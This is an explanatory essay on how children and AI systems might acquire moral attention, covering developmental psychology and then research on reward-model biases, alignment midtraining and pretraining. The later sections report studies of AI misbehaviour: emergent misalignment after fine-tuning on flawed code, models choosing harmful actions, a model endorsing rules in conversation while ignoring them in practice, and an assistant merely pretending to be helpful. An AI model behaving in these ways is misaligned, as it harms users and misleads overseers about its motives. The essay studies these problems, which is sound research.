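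In *Other to Self*, Herman (2018) draws on attachment theory, which studies the bonds between small children and their caregivers. The girl loved her mother before she had any moral lessons, and a child who loves someone has a reason to notice how that person feels. In *Moral Literacy*, Herman suggests that a child who couldn't tell persons from other things might lack something that moral development requires. She compares this to learning about causes. Even if children are born able to acquire the idea of a cause, they need certain experiences before they do.

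Herman also explains how people can learn to notice what their upbringing left out. A driver who discovers she has a blind spot learns to turn her head further. Similarly, a man who thinks his teasing is good-natured may hear from a friend that it humiliates her. He may not understand why, but he can stop, and then try to see what he has been missing. He needed only to take complaints seriously, not to be looking out for humiliation beforehand. This is a strong reply to the first step of the regress, but it works only when the person who was hurt can complain and someone listens.

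Language helps because a learner picks up other people's distinctions along with their words. Murdoch says that a child might first learn the word "love" from the lamb that followed Mary to school, and Jamieson develops the example. If M learned the word that way, by forty she will probably understand that a former lover who follows Mary around against Mary's wishes does not love her. M began with an ordinary word and an easy case, and her experience of people taught her the difference between love and obsession, which is not in the nursery rhyme. Words like "greedy" and "unfair" can work the same way, since a child who hears one of them on several occasions has a reason to look for what those occasions have in common.

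As with "green" and "grue", though, any set of occasions has many things in common. Tsu, following Wittgenstein and McDowell, says that moral sensitivity is embedded in a shared "form of life". People who find the same things painful, funny or frightening tend to extend a word to new cases in the same way. So a child can learn to notice unfairness through language because she already notices much of what other people notice. She does need some common ground with them at the start, but it could consist of reactions to pain, faces and tones of voice.

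Popper's argument established that learning needs an unlearned starting point, and these three routes don't remove that need. They do suggest that a human child's starting point might contain attachment to particular people, distress at pain, and a wish for approval. None of these directs the child's attention to lying, injustice or a broken promise, which the child learns to notice later, though someone could still call them moral and conclude that people are born with moral attention.

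### As good as a nice teenager

Aristotle distinguished good habits from practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to tell what to do in a particular situation when habit and rules don't settle it. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons apply this distinction to machines. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a system trained on a large and varied set of good decisions could act well in new but fairly routine situations. They call this "nice teenager level" morality and doubt that a machine could go further.

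Groff and Symons's main reason is that values can conflict. Suppose engineers train a system for allocating medical resources on examples of respect for individuals and of fairness across a population. When the two conflict, the system needs a way of prioritizing one over the other. If the engineers provide a third set of examples for that, the system may need a fourth to determine when to follow the third. Groff and Symons also cite Sparrow, a chatbot that Google DeepMind trained to follow 19 rules, which could not resolve conflicts between them. They argue that a wise adult can resolve such conflicts, and can also judge when a lesser promise, such as one to water a colleague's geraniums, may give way to something else that matters.

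This concession matters because, if good examples could bring a machine as far as a nice teenager, the machine would have learned to respond to many morally relevant features without starting with any moral attention. On this view, the hard part of moral learning comes later, when someone has noticed everything relevant and has to weigh it.

Their regress argument also seems to imply that people can't learn to be wise. A teenager who has learned about respect and fairness would likewise need a third set of lessons to rank them, and a fourth to apply the third, yet some teenagers grow up to be wise. Groff and Symons would say that people have a power of practical wisdom, which experience develops. But they define this power as one that neither rules nor generalisations from examples can capture. This implies almost immediately that a machine trained on examples lacks the power, but not that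 it would decide differently from a wise person. A trained network also doesn't have to work by rules that anyone could write down. Tsu reports that some philosophers who deny that moral perception depends on rules have cited neural networks in support.

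## Are children born attending to what is morally relevant?

Children are the best evidence that a learner can pick up human values from other people. But if they are born attending to who helps and who gets hurt, their success is no evidence that a learner without that attention from the start could do the same.

### Distinctions that nobody taught

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences, and too few corrections, to work out the grammar they end up using, so part of it must be inborn. He called this gap the "poverty of the stimulus". The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Susan Dwyer and the legal scholar John Mikhail have made a parallel argument about morality.

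Harman was struck by the difference between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track that loops back to the main one. In one version, a heavy man is standing on the loop, and his body will stop the trolley. In the other, a heavy object will stop it, but a man is standing in front of the object. The bystander throws the same switch and one man dies either way, but the bystander uses his body to save the five only in the first version. In an online survey that Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others published in 2007, 56% of people thought throwing the switch was permissible in the first version, and 72% thought so in the second. Few of those who judged the two versions differently could justify the difference.

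Mikhail reports similar judgements of trolley cases from children aged eight to twelve, and cites evidence that three- and four-year-olds already consider a person's purpose when two acts have the same result. Dwyer points out that children of that age also distinguish hitting someone from breaking a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school, although parents give them little explicit instruction in the difference. The argument then goes as follows:

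1. Children come to treat harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect.
2. The examples and corrections they receive fit simpler rules, such as "don't hurt people", just as well. Adults seldom state the distinction, and often can't.
3. So something inborn must lead children to it.

The second step is a claim about what children see and hear, so it needs evidence from their homes. The third step doesn't settle what is inborn. A child who has learned to predict people, as Railton describes, can tell an aim from a by-product before any moral lesson, and then only has to learn that the difference matters morally. The judgements are also less uniform than the comparison with grammar suggests. Almost all native speakers reject a garbled sentence, while the gap in the moral judgements is only 16 percentage points.

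### What a child can infer from a few scoldings

In 2016, the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues offered a different explanation for the related distinction between causing a bad result and allowing it. They argued that children could use ordinary statistics to infer how far a rule extends from the examples they hear.

Suppose a girl hears her mother scold children three times, each time for putting a toy on the stairs. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, or it might also forbid walking past a toy that someone else left there. If each of these happens ten times a week, the narrow rule has ten violations a week and the wide rule has twenty. If the scoldings are a random sample of the violations, the probability that all three are for putting a toy there is 1 under the narrow rule and ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8, under the wide rule. A girl who began by thinking the two rules equally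 likely should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9, or 89%. After six such scoldings, it would be 98%.

The girl learns from three examples because the wide rule predicts scoldings that never happen. The coffee robot's two hypotheses predicted the same detours, so its examples could not distinguish between them.

Nichols and colleagues searched transcripts of adults talking to young children and found that nearly all the relevant corrections concerned things somebody had done, as the inference requires. In their experiments, adults who saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule drew roughly the statistically justified conclusions. But the inference fails if the scoldings are not a fair sample. A mother may think it just as bad to walk past the toy, but scold nobody for it because she never sees it happen. The girl must also be able to represent the difference between doing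 and allowing before she can compare the rules.

People favoured the narrow kind of rule after a single example, and this preference might be inborn or learned from earlier rules. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested the second possibility in 2017 by teaching some adults three rules that forbade allowing something to happen, and others three rules that forbade only doing it. The first group was more likely to assume that the next rule also covered allowing. A learner can therefore acquire a bias about moral rules from earlier rules, and by adulthood it may be hard to tell from an inborn one. The participants already had a lifetime of experience with rules, though, so the experiment doesn't show that young children learn this way.

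### Helpers and hinderers

Babies are a better test of what people start with, since nobody has taught them any rules. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a circle with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. Sometimes one shape pushed it up, and sometimes another pushed it back down. When the babies could then reach for either shape, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper.

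In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) complains that researchers accepted this result too readily. Five years passed before anyone pointed out that the climber bounced attractively at the top of the hill after the helper's push, while the hinderer's push ended in a collision at the bottom. The babies might just have associated the helper with the bouncing. Hamlin and colleagues disputed this. Heyes also cites a count showing that only 37% of other laboratories' experiments had found a preference for helpers. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) ran a replication with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

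*Infants’ social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, run by ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants on the hill scene and could use the results of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who saw a climber, 49.3% chose the helper. In a comparison scene, where the shapes pushed a lifeless object, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Lucca and colleagues conclude that, at least in the hill scene, the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

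McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who include Hamlin, are more cautious about what the result means in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. Every laboratory used the same method, so if the method failed, the result would look the same as if the babies had no preference. They also mention the pandemic as a possible influence.

Hamlin has also found the preference in a different scene. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 infants videos of a toy bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on screen, 22 of the 24 infants looked longer at the helper. On average, the infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds and at the other rabbit for 6.6 seconds. Looking is harder to interpret than reaching because, as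 McMillan and colleagues note, a baby may look longer out of preference, surprise or confusion.

Averaged over all such studies, the preference looks real but moderate. In an early meta-analysis, Margoni and Surian estimated that two in three infants choose the kinder character, and found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. An update, *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and puts the figure at 64%. It found no publication bias, but the larger studies showed smaller effects. Since the ManyBabies study found no effect, the true figure is probably below 64%, and it may be close to 50% for the hill scenario.

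Even babies who prefer helpers seem to need characters who behave very consistently. Woo and colleagues repeated the ball scene with one rabbit that acted out of character once in five turns and another that never did. When the exception came last, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and only one of three analyses showed a preference. When it came first, 35 of 69 did, and no analysis showed a preference. An older brother may help a baby in the morning and snatch her toy in the afternoon. If one lapse in five is enough to confuse her, she can't learn much about the people she lives with from her preference for helpers.

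### Early does not mean inborn

A six-month-old baby has also had six months to learn, so what it does may not be innate. Heyes thinks that moral psychology has a "nativist bias", a tendency to treat whatever appears early as genetically inherited, even though infants learn very fast. She applies the same criticism to empathy, which Railton's account relies on.

Newborns often cry when they hear another baby cry. Many researchers take this as a sign of inborn empathy, but Heyes argues that inborn empathy should make newborns respond more to another baby's cries than to their own, and as much to an older baby's cries as to a newborn's. In a 1971 study, newborns cried most at recordings of their own cries, less at those of other newborns, and least at those of a six-month-old. This pattern would be expected if babies learn the response by association, since a crying baby hears her own voice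 while she is distressed, and other newborns sound similar.

Adults' reactions to other people's feelings can also change quickly. In a 1982 experiment, people played a game in which they saw somebody smile when they had reason to grimace, and grimace when they had reason to smile. After just 16 such occasions, their facial muscles were more likely than other people's to respond to a smile with a grimace, and the reverse. Heyes takes this as evidence against a fixed, inherited mechanism. It seems weaker evidence than the crying, because a brief lesson could temporarily mask an inborn response.

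If Heyes is right about the crying, even distress at another's pain might not be inborn. To learn it, a baby would need only her own distress, an ability to form associations, and a voice like other babies' voices. Heyes doesn't conclude that morality is learned, though; she says she tried to find out whether it was and failed. To show that an ability is inborn, she would want evidence that it varies with particular genes and not with experience, and that children's surroundings contain too little information to teach it. To get that evidence, researchers would have to record what children see and hear.

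### Learning from people who already know

Those surroundings may be richer than they look, because they include people the child can learn from. Heyes distinguishes this from learning about people. A child learns to recognise faces by looking at them, whether or not their owners are good at recognising faces. But she can't learn to read aloud by listening to people who can't read. The skill has to pass to her from someone who has it, and she can then learn things she would never have found out alone.

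Heyes argues that adults pass on their morality without meaning to. If a father winces when his daughter grabs a toy and brightens when she shares it, she can learn something about what he thinks is right. Parents can convey even more through how they talk. In 2015, Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes recorded parents going through a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents were equally likely to say that children should help members of their own group and members of another, but they mentioned fairness more often when they explained why members of their own group deserved help. Four-year-olds themselves express a stronger duty to help their own group. Someone who listened only for explicit rules would have missed this difference in the parents' explanations and might have concluded that the children's view was inborn.

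The daughter doesn't need to understand her father's expression as a judgement. Rats and pigeons keep doing what earned them rewards long after the rewards stop, especially if the rewards were intermittent. A father's reactions are intermittent too, because he doesn't see every quarrel over a toy, so his daughter's habit of sharing could persist in the same way. Heyes concedes that a habit of sharing toys is not yet a general rule about sharing, which may require more sophisticated learning.

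Her father's wince can also direct her attention to what he has noticed, such as the other child's tears, but only if she already responds to his face.

### Weighing other people's interests

A child who has noticed that people want different things still has to learn how much each person should count. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a mathematical model of how she could do this. The learner in the model values other people's welfare directly, infers from what others do how they weigh it, and then sets her own weights.

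The first part is a formula for what a person tries to achieve:

U = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × (sum over other people of a × that person's welfare)

Here c is how much she cares about others overall, and a is how much she values one particular person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the formula recursive because one person's utility becomes part of another's.

She can't learn a separate a for everyone she might meet. In the model, she calculates it from the weights on five principles, each covering a kind of relationship: kin, members of her own group, all people, people she exchanges favours with, and members of a wider cooperative community. For each person, she adds the weights of all the principles that cover them, plus any personal attachment. A sixth weight, on herself, determines c.

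Suppose the seven-year-old girl carrying hot chocolate past the sofa has weights of 0.5 for herself, 0.3 for kin, 0.1 for her own group and 0.1 for all people, so c is 0.5. Taking the long way round lowers her welfare by 2 points. Taking the short way doesn't affect her welfare, but it reduces that of the child on the sofa by an average of 10 points.

| Child on the sofa | Value of a | Score for the short way | Score for the long way |
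|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| A child from her own group | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| A child from another group | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |

She walks around her brother, has no preference in the second case, and walks straight past the third child. In the full model, she chooses somewhat randomly, using the same rule the coffee robot assumed its owner used.

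In the second part, the learner works backwards from other people's choices, using Bayes' rule to infer the weights that would best explain them. She also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so what she learns about one member helps her predict the rest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups. Someone who treated every relationship separately would have to learn 380 values of a, one for each person's view of every other person. Six weights per person make only 120 numbers, which can also be used to predict how people will treat someone new. The simulated learner mostly observed her own relatives and group and quickly inferred their weights, but she remained unsure about the other group even after 2,000 observations.

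Other people's weights don't determine what her own should be, so in the third part she adjusts hers in two ways. The first is "external alignment", in which she moves her weights towards those of the people she values, and further towards those she values more. Suppose she values her mother three times as much as her uncle. If her mother gives "all people" a weight of 0.4 and her uncle gives it 0, she moves her own weight towards 0.3. Her new weights may lead her to value more people, whose weights then influence hers.

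In "internal alignment," she adjusts her principles to fit her feelings. Suppose she becomes fond of a boy who belongs to neither her group nor the cooperative community. The only principle that covers him is the one about "all people," so she has to give it more weight to make her principles match her affection. She will then also value people she has never met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with. Hatred of one person can narrow her principles in the same way.

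This second process lets the model produce values that nobody in the society held before. In simulations that began with everyone favouring kin and group, impartial principles became dominant within three generations if a quarter of the people in each generation formed a new attachment to somebody at random. This took about ten generations if people formed attachments mostly to those they already met often. With internal alignment switched off, the society's values changed little.

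### What the model starts with

The learner acquires other people's weights, the norms of each group, knowledge of who trades favours with whom, and her own weights. The designers supply the rest, and a learner missing one of these parts would need a substitute for it.

| Built in | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| How well or badly each outcome turns out for each person | Learning from cries, faces and complaints what is good or bad for people |
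| The kinds of relationship that can matter | A general ability to form concepts, and many more examples |
| Who is related to whom, and who belongs to which group | Cues such as who lives together or speaks alike |
| Attachment to a caregiver | Learning to value whoever brings food and comfort |
| A wish to agree with valued people and to be consistent | Rewards for agreement, and discomfort at conflicting feelings |
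| Some concern for other people's welfare | Another motive for protecting them, such as a wish for approval |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that sensitivity to the relationships might itself be learned from a rich enough set of more abstract ideas. They regard a readiness to give some weight to others' welfare as part of a universal human core. They say that a machine with too little built in learns slowly and can't apply what it learns to new people, while one with too much built in can't represent the variety of human values.

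The first row matters most for attention. The simulated girl never has to notice her brother asleep under a blanket or find out that hot chocolate burns, because the model gives her the harm to him as a number. The model explains how she could learn how much he counts, but not how she notices what is at stake for him. It also doesn't distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, since only the outcomes enter the formula. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave for future work how people learn what contributes to welfare and how they learn rules about actions, of the kind Nichols studies.

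Heyes criticizes Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues for comparing moral learning to one of Chomsky's theories of language, in which children are born with the principles and learn only the settings. She also thinks they underrate teaching, because they dismiss explicit moral instruction as rare based on one study of two children. A parent who says "look, you've made him cry" gives the child the information that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build into their model. They do allow for some instruction, since a learner could gather from a remark such as "Family comes first!" that kin should have the largest weight.

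Concern for others is the hardest part to do without. Suppose the girl began with all her weight on herself and no attachment to anyone. The value of a would then be zero for every other person, so external alignment would give her no reason to change. Like the confidence trickster, she could infer accurately what people valued and still not care. An attachment to her mother alone is enough to start the process, and it requires no idea of right and wrong.

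## How much does pretraining decide what a model learns from feedback?

Before people judge a language model's answers, the model is pretrained to predict the next token across a vast amount of human writing. Nobody labels what is morally relevant in that writing, but a model predicts it better by representing what the writers cared about. If a story mentions coffee spilling on a sleeping child, the next sentences will probably involve a scream, cold water and guilt, and a model with no concept of a burn will predict them badly.

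Pretraining therefore gives the model an inductive bias before feedback begins, and part of this bias is a stock of concepts. A reward model that started from random weights would have to form a concept of danger to children from comparisons like the one where the judge preferred the plan that sent the robot round by the window. A reward model built from a language model probably has the concept already and only has to learn how much it should affect the score.

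The bias also affects which explanation of an example the model reaches first. The judge's choice fits both a concern for the child and a liking for courtesy, and a pretrained model has concepts of both. Training changes a network in small steps, so it tends to settle on whichever explanation requires the smaller change, and that depends on what the network learned from its reading. (The penalty that keeps a trained model close to its base gives pretraining a further hold on its answers.)

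### Freedom or love

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for these biases in ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. They wrote 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Reward models only score answers, so the researchers had each model score a list of words as possible answers, then ranked the words by score. Psychologists had already sorted these words into agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

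When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher only relative to the Gemma-based models, since their own ten top-scoring answers averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma-based models' top ten averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

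A second list of words, covering five kinds of moral concern, gave less clear results. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did, but they did this for both the best thing and the worst thing, so they may just rank those words higher in general.

To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues looked at how likely Llama and Gemma themselves were to answer with each word. The same difference appeared in the chat versions of two small models and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

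Christian and colleagues also worked out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Like direct preference optimisation, their method works backwards from the formula for a trained model to the reward, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio of a word's probability in Llama to its probability in Gemma. This logarithm exaggerates differences in words that neither model would use. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million scores 13.8, while a word that rises from 10% to 60% scores only 1.8. They therefore multiplied each score by the word's average probability in the two models, which reduces the first to almost zero and the second to 0.63. By this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

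### Can more comparisons close the gap?

Because the ten reward models came from several developers who had trained them differently, Christian and colleagues trained their own, using the same comparisons and settings and varying only the starting model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training, but then it stopped shrinking and never closed. While the gap narrowed, the Gemma-based model's score for "choice" rose and its score for "neighbors" fell, while the Llama-based model's score for "families" rose and its score for "accuracy" fell.

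They also tried a second collection of comparisons, using between 13,000 and 106,000 of them. The choice of collection made little difference, but the number of comparisons mattered, and they needed about 100,000 to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. Even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma. Other developers' Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but those developers had used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

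Christian and colleagues started from models that had already been through their makers' chat training, so these runs alone can't show that the gap began in pretraining. The word probabilities of the pretrained versions are better evidence for that. One-word answers are also a narrow test of values. But the result fits what Skalse and colleagues found about ambiguous data, that the learner's bias fills in whatever the data leave open. Presumably few people who compare chatbots' answers are choosing between freedom and love, so a larger collection would help because it contains more of the rare comparisons that bear on that choice.

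### Two readings of the same examples

Christian and colleagues could not change each company's pretraining, but in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) changed what their models read before learning from examples. They used midtraining, which is extra training on documents between pretraining and later training. The documents described an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One model read about dispatchers who follow a charter, which shares out the work by rules that ignore cost. Another read about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. Both models then learned from the same 8,192 examples. In every example, the charter's rules and the lowest cost both led to the same crew, so the examples fit either way of choosing.

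The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices. The model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both models were trained on the same examples, so only the earlier text could have caused the difference.

Next, they changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to contradict what each model had read. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects of midtraining are brittle, but the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so all the evidence that could distinguish the motives contradicted what the model had read. A good learner should revise its beliefs given such evidence, as the Bayesian robot did after a single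 detour with the laptop gone. This is still a practical concern because real training data contain mistakes, and a few mistakes could be the only examples that separate a good motive from a bad one. In conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its motives would not have revealed the change.

Reading about a rule also did less than seeing someone apply it. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model obeyed the other two 53% of the time if it had read the charter and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of reading the charter. In one model, having read it raised obedience by 34 percentage points when training used examples, but by 8 when training used rewards. In its written reasoning, the model that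 had read the charter often considered the rules, and sometimes quoted them, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

### What models have read about AI

Ordinary pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects how models behave. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design, that differed only in the pretraining material about AI. The added documents made up about 1% of the text. Each test question described a situation and offered one acceptable and one harmful action.

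| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, situations like those in the added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the ordinary model may have had little tendency either way. Adding good examples did more than removing bad ones, possibly because the added documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while a model trained on almost no text about AI had few examples of such choices to learn from.

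All four models then received the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the model pretrained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Adding the good documents only in the last tenth of pretraining achieved most of the benefit. But the model pretrained on extra documents about misbehaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply imitate the AI described in their training data.

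OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeats the test on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on the good documents, a second on the bad ones and a third on neither, and all three then had the same training in reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original test. On most tests of conversation, the two copies trained on documents about AI did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. The three did not clearly differ when they acted as agents.

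OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more salient to the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. If so, training on them affected what the model attended to more than what it favoured.

The kind of document may matter too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, improved behaviour on tasks unlike the training. The improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. An effect of pretraining can also stay largely hidden until later training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models trained from the start on text about a desirable AI character scored 2.8 points better than ordinary models on a test of misalignment when pretraining ended. After fine-tuning that drew on the character,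 the gap was 18.2 points.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to track the opinions Llama and Qwen models expressed during fine-tuning on example answers and then during training on comparisons. They first kept the base model fixed and varied the set of example answers.

Fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, made a small Llama model much more likely to give neutral answers about immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a collection of artificial exercises, made it more supportive of immigration. Both shifts matched the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers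 use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

Training on standard comparisons then did little to change the models' opinions, probably because the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar views. Bhatia and colleagues therefore created pairs with opposite views. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs strongly reinforced an opinion that a model already leaned towards, but only partly moved the model towards the opposite one.

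Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in its Gemini models in 2026. It fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on example answers and left out the later stages of training. On safety tests, the resulting models performed remarkably close to the released ones. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed little to what the tests measured, but it doesn't show how much came from pretraining and how much from the examples. The company has also found that removing examples of bad behaviour from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. This would make sense if some of the behaviour came from pretraining, though Google DeepMind is considering seven explanations.

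Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models on each of two collections of examples, three times each, and measured 32 irrational habits, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar habits than models with the same fine-tuning data. However, the two base models also differed in architecture, which could explain some of this similarity, and findings about habits of reasoning may not apply to moral values.

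Bhatia and colleagues seem to find that fine-tuning matters more, and Itzhak and colleagues that pretraining does, but the two results are compatible. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers on the topics that Bhatia and colleagues tested, whereas ordinary fine-tuning examples probably contain little about how to treat survival and mortality rates. Fine-tuning may determine how a model responds on the topics its examples cover, with pretraining determining the rest. The dispatchers likewise followed what they had read until a few examples contradicted it.

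### A narrow lesson that spreads

Examples can also change a model's behaviour in situations they don't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, which changed its apparent purpose. One explanation is that the model infers what sort of author would write such code. The flawed examples could come from someone who is careless only about code or from someone who doesn't mind hurting people, and a model whose pretraining text describes both kinds of person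 can easily take on the second character.

Nadaf looked for such a character in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, describing the speaker once as dangerously reckless and once as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two readings was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout a narrow fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model, without the fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

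This is good evidence that the pattern existed before the narrow fine-tuning. But the model had already been through chat training, so pretraining may not have produced the pattern, and blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The original contrast also didn't reappear in Nadaf's own runs, where models trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on the course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

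*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that pretraining plays a role. The internal activity that a question produced in the pretrained model partly predicted how misaligned the model's answer would be after narrow fine-tuning. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually avoided it with little loss of task performance. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rival explanations rest on different models and data, so researchers still can't test them against each other.

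Good behaviour can spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic situations and found improvements in areas outside the training. However, Tice and colleagues found that adding good documents to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Learned from data, or chosen with the data?

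Pretraining seems to offer a way out of the regress in which a learner needs moral attention to learn from moral examples, but can only acquire that attention from such examples. A language model can learn to represent burns, promises and humiliation because they help it predict what people write, much as Railton's child learns what hurts people because she depends on them. Its designers don't need to give it a list of morally relevant features, and feedback can then build on the concepts it has learned. This is a strong reply to the claim that a moral bias must be built in.

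A pretrained model's moral attention may come from the people who wrote its training text. A camera in the living room records the rug as faithfully as the child, but a parent describing the morning mentions the child and leaves out the rug. A model trained on human writing therefore learns from people who already know what to notice, in the way Heyes describes, so pretraining is weak evidence that a machine could acquire moral attention from raw experience of the world. But children also learn from such people, and nobody concludes that they were born with their parents' moral views.

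Developers also choose the pretraining text, and the experiment by Tice and colleagues shows how much 1% of it can matter. In that sense, pretraining moves the problem from choosing features to choosing what the model reads. The new problem is easier in that nobody has to think of the sleeping child in advance, but the effects of the choice are harder to foresee. For example, Meta and Google presumably didn't intend one model to favour freedom and the other love.

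Human writing also describes con artists, who notice what other people fear and use it against them. A model trained on text about both con artists and kind people can represent either, and later training has to bring out the right one. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a case where that training might fail. A model that learns it is meant to be an AI assistant could assume that the assistant is sincerely helpful or that it is only pretending to be. If both kinds of assistant would give the same answers in training, feedback can't correct a wrong initial assumption. This is speculative, but it has the same structure as the problem of the rational and anti-rational owners, who behaved identically.

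A more direct test of where the attention comes from would remove people's remarks about harm and fairness from the pretraining text, keep everything else, and measure how many more comparisons a reward model needed before it gave weight to the child. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, which is much easier to isolate than concern about harm, because that concern appears in writing as varied as recipes, novels and kettle instructions.

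## Do language models notice what is morally relevant?

A language model can learn from pretraining what a burn is and why people fear burns, and still write a plan that involves carrying hot coffee past a sleeping child. Moral sensitivity requires picking out the morally relevant features of a situation and acting on them, and a model could lack either ability. In most moral tests, the model reads a short story and gives a verdict. These tests reveal little about the first ability, because the story's writer has already picked out the relevant features.

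### How a story does the noticing

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe five ways in which writers do this:

- They include only the details that matter.
- They describe those details in loaded words, such as "steal", "lie" or "save".
- They set up a dilemma and end by asking what to do.
- They leave out anything striking but irrelevant, such as the weather or the furniture.
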